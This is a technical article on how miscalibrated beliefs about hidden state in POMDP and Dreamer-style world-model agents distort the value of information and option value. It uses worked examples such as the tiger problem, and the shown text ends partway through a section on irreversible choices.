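# How errors in a world model's belief about hidden state change an agent's information-seeking

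## Hidden state, belief and the agent that acts on it

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. An agent can practice inside the model and learn from the results, which usually takes fewer resources than learning in the environment itself. In most environments, though, an agent can observe only some of the facts that matter for its task. A camera does not show what is behind a closed door, and a single video frame does not show how fast a ball is moving. The relevant facts that the agent cannot observe directly make up the hidden state. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over those facts, given everything it has observed and done so far.

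The agent's belief affects both which action looks best and whether the agent should act now or first look, ask or wait. A delivery robot has good reason to read the sign by the lift if it is unsure which of two floors it is on, but no reason if it is sure of its floor. An error in the belief can therefore lead an agent to skip a check it needs or keep making checks that cannot help, even if its goals and planning are otherwise sound.

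### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought POMDP methods from operations research into AI. Its example is a robot lost in an office building. The robot's wheels slip, corridors look alike, and it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

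A POMDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of possible observations $\Omega$. Three functions tie them together. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for that action, and $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $s'$. The agent never sees $s$. It keeps a belief $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and a filter updates this belief after each action and observation by Bayes' rule:

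$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays put. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of the identical cells and moves east. Before it looks, the four cells have probabilities 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and rescaling gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief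 is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal about its position from two observations that only ruled out the goal cell.

An agent that keeps this belief can discard the rest of its history. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for every future observation and reward, whatever the agent does next, so no further detail about the past could improve its choice. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the result to Karl Åström's 1965 work and adds that other sufficient statistics can exist besides the belief. This matters for neural networks because their memories do not resemble a list of probabilities.

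The result lets a planner treat the belief itself as the state of an ordinary, fully observed decision problem, in which the reward for action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a filter built from a correct model of the environment yields the true probabilities of the states, so the expected reward under the belief equals the true expected reward. This argument depends on the filter being correct, and an agent with a faulty filter can pursue situations that it wrongly expects to be rewarding.

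### What an observation is worth

Let $V(b)$ be the expected total reward of acting as well as possible from belief $b$. Suppose the agent can buy an observation at cost $c$ without disturbing the hidden state, and let $b_o$ be its belief after observing $o$. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the observation instead of before it, less the cost:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b)\,V(b_o) \;-\; V(b) \;-\; c$$

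If the same plan would be best whatever the observation turned out to be, the first two terms cancel, leaving $-c$. An observation is therefore worth making only if it could change what the agent does. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the difference between the first two terms is never negative. This is because the value of any fixed plan is a straight-line function of the belief, and $V$ is the upper edge of all those lines, so it sags in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and rises towards the corners, where the agent knows the state.

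In this formula, the belief determines how likely each observation seems, what the agent would believe after it, and how well the agent expects to do without observing. A wrong belief can therefore distort the apparent value of observing in several ways at once, while the actual benefit depends on the true probabilities.

In a POMDP, any action can both affect the task and provide information. Asking for directions delays the robot, and driving forward can reveal that the corridor was a dead end (through a crash, in Kaelbling and colleagues' example). A planner that solves the whole problem accounts for the information each action provides without calculating its value separately. Most learned agents do not calculate the value of information either, so the value-of-information formula serves as a standard for what their policies should have learned.

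### One time step of a Dreamer agent

Exact filtering requires the functions $T$ and $O$ and a sum over every possible state. An agent that learns from camera images lacks the functions and cannot compute the sum, so it has to learn a filter. The most important design here is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* for an agent called PlaNet. The later Dreamer agents also use it, and Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) still count it among the dominant architectures for control from images in *Biased Dreams*.

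An RSSM splits the agent's internal state into a deterministic memory $h_t$, which is the activation vector of a recurrent network, and a random latent variable $z_t$, which the agent samples at each step. Hafner and colleagues wanted both because a purely random state made it hard to remember anything over many steps, while a purely deterministic one could not represent several possible futures and let the planner exploit the model's mistakes.

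The third Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, goes through a time step as follows, with $o_t$ for the current image:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The recurrent network $f$ first updates the memory $h_t$ with the last latent sample and the last action. A second network then computes the latent prior $p$, a forecast of what the next image will contribute, from the memory alone. When the image arrives, an encoder combines it with the memory to compute the latent posterior $q$. The agent draws one sample $z_t$ from $q$. The actor, the network that holds the policy, takes $(h_t, z_t)$ and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. The agent samples one of these actions without searching ahead.

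Other networks reconstruct the image from $(h_t, z_t)$ and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training on stored experience improves those predictions and also pulls the latent prior and posterior towards each other. The image does not feed directly into the memory, so the agent can remember only what passes through the sample $z_t$.

The actor learns almost entirely from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state in stored experience, and the world model continues from there for about 16 steps while the actor chooses the actions. The model receives no new images during the rollout, so at each step it samples the latent state from its prior instead of using an image. A critic network estimates the rewards beyond the horizon, and training shifts the actor towards actions that led to high imagined returns, with a small bonus for randomness in its choices.

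That stand-in can make it worthwhile for the agent to look for information. For example, a maze might end in a fork with the reward on one side, and a sign a few steps out of the way near the entrance might show which side. In a good model, when the agent imagines walking to the sign, the latent prior is spread over the sign's two possible readings. The model samples one reading, its memory carries that reading to the fork, and the imagined agent turns the right way more often than it would have without the detour. If the latent prior has already settled on one reading, the imagined sign adds no information. The detour then only adds steps, and the actor learns to skip it.

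### Where the belief sits

The actor receives $h_t$ and a single sample from the latent posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, never the distribution itself, as *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the second Dreamer paper, specifies. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2022), in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration*, observe that most world-model agents use either one sample from the latent belief or its mean. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats the posterior as the agent's belief and adds that this enables uncertainty-aware planning. That reading is common and natural, since the posterior is a probability distribution and conditions on the past as well as the present.

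Suppose that, at the fork, $z$ alone represented the agent's belief about the reward, and the agent had no idea which side the reward was on. Half the time it would draw "left", exactly as it would after reading a sign pointing left, so the actor could not treat the two cases differently. Zhang and colleagues average the policy over many draws to improve exploration. This makes fuller use of the distribution but does not by itself solve the problem, because an unsure agent's average chance of walking to the sign can never exceed the larger of its chances when certain of left and when certain of right. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general criticism of an earlier method that conditioning a policy on a single sampled state is suboptimal.

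Dreamer escapes this trap to the extent that $h_t$ records the doubt. A memory that registers "no sign read yet" is enough, and nothing in it need look like a probability. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans this way too: it compares $h_t$ to the belief just before the current observation and $z_t$ to a random effect that helps to reproduce that observation. (Its simplified policy takes $h_t$ alone, where Dreamer's actor takes both.)

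Some evidence suggests that recurrent memories can come to encode beliefs without being trained to. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in small problems where the exact belief could be computed or closely approximated. During training, the memories shared increasing information with the beliefs about task-relevant variables and decreasing information with the beliefs about irrelevant ones. Agents whose memories shared more information with the relevant beliefs earned higher returns. These agents had no world model, so the finding makes it plausible, but does not establish, that Dreamer's $h_t$ encodes an implicit belief. Avalos and colleagues stress that neither recurrent memories nor the usual additions to them guarantee a summary good enough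 for acting well.

The spread of the latent posterior is therefore a poor measure of the agent's uncertainty. When the agent faces a blank wall, the posterior can be narrow because the image is clear, even though the agent cannot tell which corridor the wall belongs to. Researchers have to extract the agent's belief from $h_t$ and $z_t$ together.

Some newer designs store the belief differently. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) presents a model that carries several latent samples forward in parallel, as a particle filter does. The model outperformed single-sample versions in a game where the agent must evade predators that switch strategy at random. Dreamer 4 drops the RSSM. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, its transformer predicts the next latent from a fixed window of recent ones, so a fact last visible before that window cannot directly affect the prediction.

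### Calibration and the ways a belief goes wrong

A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. Collect all the moments at which the filter assigns probability 0.8 to some state, and that state should hold in 80% of them. In symbols, with $\hat b_t$ for the learned belief,

$$\Pr\big(s_t = s \,\mid\, \hat b_t(s) = p\big) = p$$

An exact filter passes this test, but so does a filter that ignores every observation and always reports the long-run frequencies. Judging a belief properly therefore also requires comparing it with the belief that the evidence warrants, which is possible in the four-cell corridor. In the table, the exact, latent-collapse and mistracking rows follow from the corridor's rules, and the numbers in the remaining rows are invented to illustrate the faults.

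| Belief after two moves east, goal not seen | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Underconfidence | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.38 |
| False certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent collapse | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Mistracking | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

An overconfident belief is narrower than the evidence warrants, and an underconfident one is wider. False certainty is the extreme form of overconfidence, in which the belief assigns all the probability to one state although the evidence leaves others possible. That state may be the true one by luck, as it would be 74 times in 100 in this corridor, but false certainty is still a fault because it leaves the robot with no reason to check.

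A belief mistracks when it follows the wrong state because of forgetting, wrong updating or drift. The filter in the table updates as if every move east were a move west, so its belief ends up at the wrong end of the corridor. That belief is about as sharp as the overconfident one, but a mistracking belief can also be vague, since the definition does not require sharpness.

Latent collapse is a training failure in which the latent posterior equals the latent prior, so that observations no longer inform the latent variable. The filter in the table has a perfect model of the effects of its moves but ignores its observations, so it assigns probability 0.30 to being at the goal right after an observation that did not show the goal. Its probabilities are still calibrated over many runs, so a calibration test alone will not detect this fault. In an RSSM, the memory also stops receiving information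 from observations, because that information reaches it only through $z$. The posterior should equal the prior at a step where the agent could fully predict the image, so equality is a fault only when the observation contains new information.

Researchers use the word "collapse" for two different things. In the literature on variational autoencoders, the family of networks from which the RSSM descends, it has the sense just given. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as the posterior matching the prior for every input, and *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives* (2020) notes that the latent variables are then useless. Elsewhere, a belief "collapses" when it shrinks to a single state, which is false certainty. The first kind leaves the agent as unsure after an observation as it was before, so it might go on looking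 because nothing it sees settles the matter, or it might learn that looking never helps. An agent with the second kind sees no reason to look.

Hafner and colleagues built a safeguard against each problem into DreamerV3. Training stops pulling the latent prior and posterior together once the gap between them falls below a set threshold, which keeps the latent from losing all its information. Each latent distribution also includes a 1% uniform component, so none can become fully deterministic. This second safeguard applies only to $z$, so it cannot correct a memory $h$ that has settled on one answer.

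Doubt about the hidden state also differs from two other kinds of uncertainty that world-model researchers discuss. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data about it. An agent with a perfect model of the maze has no epistemic uncertainty but may still not know which way to turn. Researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, the spread between the predictions of several separately trained models. Berger and colleagues found that in RSSMs this measure can fall during an imagined rollout even as the rollout diverges from what would happen in the environment.

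These definitions suggest a causal chain. Training leaves an error in the belief, the error changes how valuable information seems, and the agent then looks, asks or waits more or less than it should. Each step could fail. The error may concern facts that no decision depends on, or it may change the apparent value of looking too little to affect whether the agent looks. An actor could also learn to correct for a filter's consistent errors, for example by treating a reported probability of 0.95 as 0.7 if such reports are usually right about 70% of the time. Finding a poor belief and poor information-seeking in the same agent is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other, unless someone has changed the belief and seen the behaviour change as a result.

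## Decision theory: what information seems worth to an agent with a wrong belief

An agent has to estimate the value of an observation before making it. The estimate depends on the agent's belief about the hidden state and on how it expects the observation to change that belief, and either can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a robot may drive past the floor sign by the lift because it is sure that it is on the fourth floor when it is on the seventh, even though it knows exactly how reliable the sign is. Another robot may be rightly unsure of its floor but drive past because it thinks the sign is usually wrong.

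Let $b$ be the belief that the evidence warrants and $\hat b$ the belief that the agent holds. Hats on other symbols also mark the agent's own version of them. The agent's estimate of the value of information is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOI}} = \sum_o \widehat{\Pr}(o \mid \hat b)\,\hat V(\hat b_o) - \hat V(\hat b) - c$$

while its actual gain is

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,U(b_o, \hat b_o) - U(b, \hat b) - c$$

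Here $U(b,\hat b)$ is the expected return, under the warranted belief $b$, of the plan the agent picks when it believes $\hat b$. The agent decides whether to look based only on the estimate.

In economics, Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, call the two faults retrospective bias, a wrong interpretation of a signal that has arrived, and prospective bias, a wrong forecast of how a future signal will change one's belief. They prove that an agent's updating rule and forecast together completely determine its wrong model of its signals, and that little about one can usually be inferred from the other. In a Dreamer agent, the encoder interprets signals and the latent prior makes the forecasts. Because the actor learns from imagined rollouts, it can learn the wrong value of looking from a faulty latent prior even if the encoder interprets every image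 correctly.

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is small enough that the effect of such errors can be calculated. An agent stands before two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues. The version here ends when the agent opens a door and has no discounting.

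A reading of "left" and a reading of "right" cancel out, so the belief depends only on the lead, the number of readings by which one side is ahead. Each reading multiplies the odds by $r = 0.85/0.15 = 17/3$. At a lead of $n$, the probability that the tiger is on the leading side is

$$b_n = \frac{r^n}{1+r^n}$$

which gives 0.85, 0.970, 0.995 and 0.999 for leads of one to four. Opening the other door then has an expected reward of $10b_n - 100(1-b_n) = 110b_n - 100$, or −6.5, 6.7, 9.4 and 9.9. Without listening it is −45.

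The remaining quantity is the cost of reaching a given lead. Each listen moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. An agent that stops at a lead of $n$ ends up $n$ ahead on the true side with probability $b_n$ and $n$ ahead on the wrong side otherwise, an average of $n(2b_n - 1)$. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the average number of listens:

$$N_n = \frac{n(2b_n-1)}{0.7}$$

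Listening until one side is one, two, three or four readings ahead takes an average of 1, 2.7, 4.2 and 5.7 listens, respectively. Subtracting these numbers from the corresponding rewards leaves −7.5, 4.0, 5.2 and 4.2, so the best rule is to listen until one side is three readings ahead.

Now suppose that the filter weighs evidence wrongly. In tempered updating, it raises each likelihood to a power $\beta$:

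$$\hat b'(s) \propto \hat b(s)\,O(s,o)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. A larger $\beta$ makes the belief move too far after each reading, and a smaller one makes it move too little. In the tiger problem, this error is equivalent to the agent misjudging how reliable its hearing is. An agent with $\beta = 2$ treats each reading as 97% reliable, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ treats it as 70% reliable.

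There are reasons to expect this kind of error in a learned filter. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, considers an agent that chooses its new belief $q$ by trading off closeness to the old belief $p$ against fit to the evidence, minimizing

$$D(q \,\|\, p) - \beta \sum_s q(s)\log O(s,o)$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. Equal weights give Bayes' rule, and any other weight gives exactly the tempered update. Some statisticians recommend $\beta < 1$ as protection against a wrong model. Machine-learning researchers have put similar weights into the training of variational autoencoders, the RSSM's parent family. Strzalecki also shows that a strong enough penalty on uncertainty itself makes the best $q$ put all its probability on one state, which is false certainty. The exact results assume that the likelihoods are given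 and that $q$ can take any shape. A network that learns its likelihoods while it learns to update need not follow the formula.

Each agent in the table makes the same error when planning as when updating. Its expectations therefore come from the formulas above with 0.85 replaced by the reliability it assumes, while its actual results are calculated with 0.85.

| Power β | Supposed reliability | Opens at a lead of | Listens, expected / actual | Return, expected / actual | Actual return if it may leave for 0 |
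|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 4 | 9.2 / 5.7 | −2.5 / 4.2 | 0 (leaves at once) |
| 1 | 85% | 3 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 97% | 2 | 2.1 / 2.7 | 7.8 / 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 1 | 1 / 1 | 8.4 / −7.5 | −7.5 |

The overconfident agent with $\beta = 2$ stops listening too early. It expects to open the wrong door in 0.1% of games but does so in 3%. The underconfident agent with $\beta = 0.5$ listens more than it should, as long as it has to open a door eventually. It loses only about one point as a result, slightly less than the overconfident agent loses.

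The option to leave with 0 points reverses the underconfident agent's behavior. It expects its best plan to score −2.5, so it prefers to leave. Listening once before deciding does not look better, because after one reading the agent would be only 70% sure and would still expect a slight loss from going on. It would leave whichever side it heard, having lost 1 point by listening. The agent therefore leaves immediately, although its plan would actually have scored 4.2 points on average.

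Overconfidence and underconfidence can therefore both suppress information-seeking. An overconfident agent may not look because it thinks it already knows enough, while an underconfident one may not look because it thinks it would need too many observations to learn enough. Underconfidence can also make an agent look too much, depending on what other actions are available. An experimenter who sees an agent decline to look cannot tell from that alone which way its belief is wrong.

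An agent may decline to seek information even when its belief is not wrong. In *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025), a decision-maker with a correct model can acquire information about a changing state at a fixed cost plus a variable cost. Some versions of the problem contain "learning traps", where it is optimal for an agent that starts out sufficiently uninformed never to acquire information, although it would keep acquiring it forever if it had started with a better idea of the state.

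Many errors have no effect on behavior. Repeating the calculation for other values of $\beta$ shows that the agent opens at a lead of three for any $\beta$ between about 0.69 and 1.23. It can therefore believe its hearing is anywhere from 77% to 89% reliable and still listen exactly as often as a calibrated agent. At about 1.24, it starts opening at a lead of two and loses more than a point per game. Because behavior changes only at such thresholds, the size of a calibration error is a poor guide to how many points the agent will lose unless one also knows where the thresholds are.

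### Separating the two errors

Each agent in the table uses a single $\beta$ for both updating and planning. Giving the filter and the planner different values shows which fault causes the harm. The agents below may leave for a payoff of 0. "Forecast" means the reliability the planner assumes for future listens.

| Filter | Forecast | Opens at a lead of | Average listens | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
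| Correct | Correct | 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| β = 2 | Correct | 2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Correct | β = 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| β = 0.5 | Correct | 5 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Correct | β = 0.5 | leaves at once | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident agent's loss comes entirely from its filter. Its exaggerated forecast does no harm because it doesn't change whether the agent takes another reading. At a lead of two, the agent takes one, as it should. At a lead of three, it stops, since even a perfect reading could add only 0.6, less than the 1 deducted for taking it. The underconfident agent leaves because of its forecast. With a correct forecast and the same sluggish filter, it would stay and listen too much, because it would keep expecting the next reading to be decisive.

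A belief can also be wrong from the start, even if the agent updates and forecasts correctly. In this game, a correct planner stops listening once it is about 98% sure where the tiger is. Suppose a memory error has left it 99% sure that the tiger is on the left when the evidence warrants 50%. It opens the right-hand door at once, expecting a payoff of 8.9, and averages −45. If the error had left it 97% sure, it would have listened again, had some chance to discover the mistake, and averaged −3.2. Raising its unwarranted confidence from 97% to 99% lowers its average payoff far more than raising it from 50% to 97%, because at 99% it opens a door without listening again.

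Bohren and Hauser find a similar pattern in a problem with continuous signals. A firm can investigate two technologies, one after the other, at a cost of 0.1 each, and then adopt one. A good technology is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. Each investigation yields a signal of quality with noise variance 1, but the firm assumes a different variance, which amounts to tempered updating with $\beta$ equal to one over the assumed variance. The firm investigates the second technology too rarely whether it overestimates or underestimates the noise, and the shortfall grows with the size of the error.

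They then correct one bias at a time. A firm that thinks its signals are less noisy than they are would search too much if only its forecast were wrong, but it searches too little because it also overreacts to a promising first signal. A firm that thinks its signals are noisier than they are searches too much if its forecast is corrected but it still updates too slowly, as in the tiger problem. Correcting an agent's forecast without correcting how it updates can therefore turn too little search into too much. These results are for one set of payoffs, and the balance between the two biases shifts with the size of the error.

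Laboratory experiments suggest that people's errors in updating their beliefs affect their demand for information. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, measured how people value noisy information that guides an economic decision. Subjects undervalued high-quality information and disproportionately preferred information that might bring certainty. Both biases appeared to come mainly from how they updated their beliefs.

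In people, though, $\beta$ varies with signal strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were and underweighted strong ones. A learned filter could be uneven in the same way, and an average calibration score would then hide opposite errors about different observations. An agent with such a filter might keep spending effort on weak signals and skip the one observation that would settle the question.

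### When information does harm

For an agent that updates correctly and plans optimally, free information can never lower the expected return. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, states the theorem for POMDPs. If $\mathcal{I}_1$ is one body of information and $\mathcal{I}_2$ contains everything in it and possibly more, then

$$V(\mathcal{I}_2) \ge V(\mathcal{I}_1)$$

where $V$ is the value of the best policy that uses the information. The reason is simple: the better-informed agent can ignore the extra information and do what it would have done without it. Dixon lists errors in the filter as a separate risk, and the theorem gives no protection against them. An agent with a faulty filter could also ignore what it observes, but it has no reason to. The observation has changed its belief, and its plan follows the changed belief.

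In a version of the tiger problem, the agent listens once without penalty, then must open a door or leave for a reward of 0. After the reading, a calibrated agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, calculates that opening a door would average −6.5, and leaves. The reading neither helps nor harms it. The agent with $\beta = 2$ is 97% sure and expects 6.7 from opening a door, so it opens one and gets −6.5 on average. Without the reading, it would have left and received 0.

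In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) considers updating rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, regardless of how the observation was produced. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one under which extra information never hurts in any decision problem and always helps in some. Tempered updating, for example, does not meet this condition.

The failures differ in severity. In Whitmeyer's example, an agent can stay put and get 0 or take a gamble that pays 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, so it should gamble only if the good state is at least 60% likely. The agent initially believes the good state is 50% likely. A signal then either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 56%. A Bayesian agent stays put either way. An agent that overreacts to the favorable signal raises the probability to 62.5% and gambles, losing 1.7 on average.

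An underreacting agent makes a less harmful mistake. Suppose its belief always moves only half as far as it should, and three equally likely signals warrant beliefs of 0, 62.5% and 87.5%. The middle signal should make the agent gamble, but its belief rises only to 56%, short of the 60% needed, so it doesn't. It averages about 4.6, where a Bayesian would average 5. A coarser signal that merged the two favorable readings into one warranting 75% would have raised its belief above 60%, and it would have averaged the full 5. The agent therefore does worse with the more detailed signal than with the coarser one, though still better than with no signal.

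That holds in general. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that an agent whose belief stops somewhere between its old belief and the correct new one never does worse with information than without it. For an agent that overshoots the correct belief, there is always a decision problem in which the loss from information is arbitrarily large. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) likewise concludes that an aversion to near-certain beliefs is relatively harmless and better than an attraction to them.

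This argument for building filters that err on the side of doubt applies only to information that the agent receives anyway. The underconfident agent in the tiger problem loses 5.2 points because it never takes a reading. When taking a reading reduces the agent's reward, underconfidence in the sensor can lose more points than moderate overconfidence, as the last column of the first tiger table shows.

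An agent can detect the harm only by comparing its belief with actual outcomes. Judged by the belief alone, switching to a new plan after an observation always looks at least as good as keeping the old one. Whitmeyer shows that this holds for any updating rule in this class. An agent that overreacts can therefore keep taking readings that hurt it and count each one as a gain.

### Planners that put no price on information

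A correct belief is not enough either, if the planner has no way of giving credit for learning. The best-known case is QMDP, an approximation that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. It first solves the much easier problem in which the agent can see the state, which gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then averages those values over the belief:

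$$Q_{\mathrm{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This is the right value if the agent is unsure of the state now but will see it after its next step, whatever that step is. A QMDP agent assumes this will happen, so it never gives up expected reward for a more informative action.

This fault doesn't show in the tiger problem. QMDP assumes the state will be visible after the next step, so it values listening at 9, a reward of −1 followed by a certain 10. That beats opening a door until the agent is 99.1% sure, so the agent opens at a lead of three, which is the optimal rule. This works only because listening is also the only way to wait. If we add an action that does nothing and has a reward of −0.5, QMDP values it at 9.5. The agent then waits forever, because it learns nothing from waiting.

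Listening can thus be a poor sign that an agent values information. In the original game, Kaelbling and colleagues find that with one step left, the best action at any belief between 10% and 90% is to listen, even though the agent can't use what it hears. Listening is best only because its penalty is smaller than the expected loss from guessing. An experiment meant to measure information-seeking needs another action with the same penalty that gives the agent no information.

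Certainty-equivalent control replaces the belief with a single best estimate of the state and acts as if that estimate were true. In the tiger problem, the agent would assume the tiger was behind one door, open the other, and expect a reward of 10 every time. It would never listen, and starting from a 50–50 belief, its average reward would be −45. Even with a perfectly calibrated filter, it behaves like an agent with false certainty, because the planner doesn't receive the filter's uncertainty. A Dreamer actor would have a similar handicap if its memory held no information about uncertainty and it had to act on a single latent sample.

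An agent can act optimally on the mean of its belief alone if the environment is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the penalty is quadratic, and the agent's actions do not affect how much its sensors reveal. Two such agents with the same mean act alike, even if one is more certain than the other. The width of the belief matters only because it affects later updates.

The result no longer holds when actions can change what the agent learns. An action then both steers the system and probes it so that later steering will be better. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the conflict between these two purposes in the early 1960s and called it dual control. For example, an engineer might give a motor a small push that steering doesn't require, to find out how heavy its load is. A certainty-equivalent controller never makes that push, because it treats its estimate of the load as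 correct. Exact dual control means solving the full POMDP, which is rarely feasible, so practical controllers often add a separate bonus for probing. The designer's bonus then determines how much the agent probes, which may have little to do with what the information is worth.

Planning only one step ahead can also make information seem worthless. If a calibrated tiger agent has the option of leaving, a single listen is worth −1, because the agent would be 85% sure afterwards and would still leave. Two listens together are worth about 3, because they agree 74.5% of the time and then justify opening a door. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) describes the general principle, established by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984, that a small amount of information is almost always worth nothing because it is too weak to change the decision. An agent that judges each observation separately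 can therefore turn down a series of observations that would be worthwhile together.

### When an observation is worth computing

Planners that do account for future observations are limited instead by computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps considered, and every possible observation adds branches. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) use the value of information to decide which branches to compute. At each belief, their planner compares a closed-loop value, for which it considers every possible observation before choosing the next action, with an open-loop value, for which it ignores the coming observation. The difference is the value of taking that observation into account. If it is less than a set fraction $\kappa$ of the closed-loop value, the planner skips the observation.

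Calculating both values exactly would save nothing, so the planner gives every action a second version that returns a blank observation. It applies a small penalty to the version that uses the real observation, and an ordinary tree search then picks between the two. The loss from skipping observations grows at most in proportion to $\kappa$, but the guarantee is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerance of 1% allows a loss of up to a fifth of the largest possible return over a long horizon.

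The planner did much better than that in simulation. Laouar and colleagues tested it on three tasks with many possible observations, which were following a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging an opponent using range sensors that can return about 1.5 million different readings. It earned more reward than every competing planner on all three, because ignoring unhelpful observations let it search further ahead. On the rock task, even a planner that ignored all future observations beat a standard one that considered them all.

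The planner that did worst on every task had a bonus for observations that seemed informative based on their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Such a bonus can lead an agent to seek observations unrelated to its reward. Laouar and colleagues point out that two observations can lead to very different beliefs but still call for the same action, so a large change in belief does not prove that an observation was valuable. Similarly, a large calibration error may have little effect on reward.

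These experiments gave every planner a correct model of the task and the same method of updating its belief, so they compare ways of planning and do not test the effect of a wrong belief. The planner calculates both values from its belief, so an error in the belief would affect both. An overconfident planner would conclude that observations rarely change its plan and would skip them to save time. Laouar and colleagues note a related danger even with a correct model. If the search is slow to discover why observations are valuable, the planner may keep ignoring them and never collect the evidence that would show their value.

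## Decision theory: what keeping options open seems worth

Listening for the tiger postpones an act that the agent cannot take back. An irreversible act gives up the chance to use whatever the agent would have learned later. Economists studying nature conservation put a value on that chance in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered permanent development of a wilderness when the future benefits of preserving it were uncertain. Both they and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that postponing development can be best even when development looks profitable on average, because news may arrive that would change the decision. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, applies this reasoning to business investments, most of which firms can delay but cannot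 undo.

The OECD's account of the idea has three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An agent can be wrong about any of them. It may think it already knows the state, that it can undo the act, or that it will learn nothing by waiting.

### An irreversible choice

Suppose that committing to a project pays 1 if the hidden state is good and −2 if it is bad. Waiting one step reveals the state, and the agent then commits only if the state is good, but the delay multiplies the payoff by 0.9. If $p$ is the probability of the good state, the two choices are worth

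$$\text{commit: } p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.9\,p$$

When the evidence warrants $p = 0.7$, committing is worth 0.10 and waiting is worth 0.63. The option value, which is the expected gain from keeping the choice open until more is known, is therefore 0.53. Waiting avoids an average loss of 0.60 from the bad state, but the delay loses an average of 0.07 from the good state.

Arrow and Fisher's own measure, quasi-option value, instead compares waiting for news with waiting without any prospect of news, which here gives 0.63 − 0.09 = 0.54. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this from the value of information in the whole decision problem. In the example, that value is 0.63 − 0.10 = 0.53, because an agent with no prospect of news would commit at once and get 0.10.

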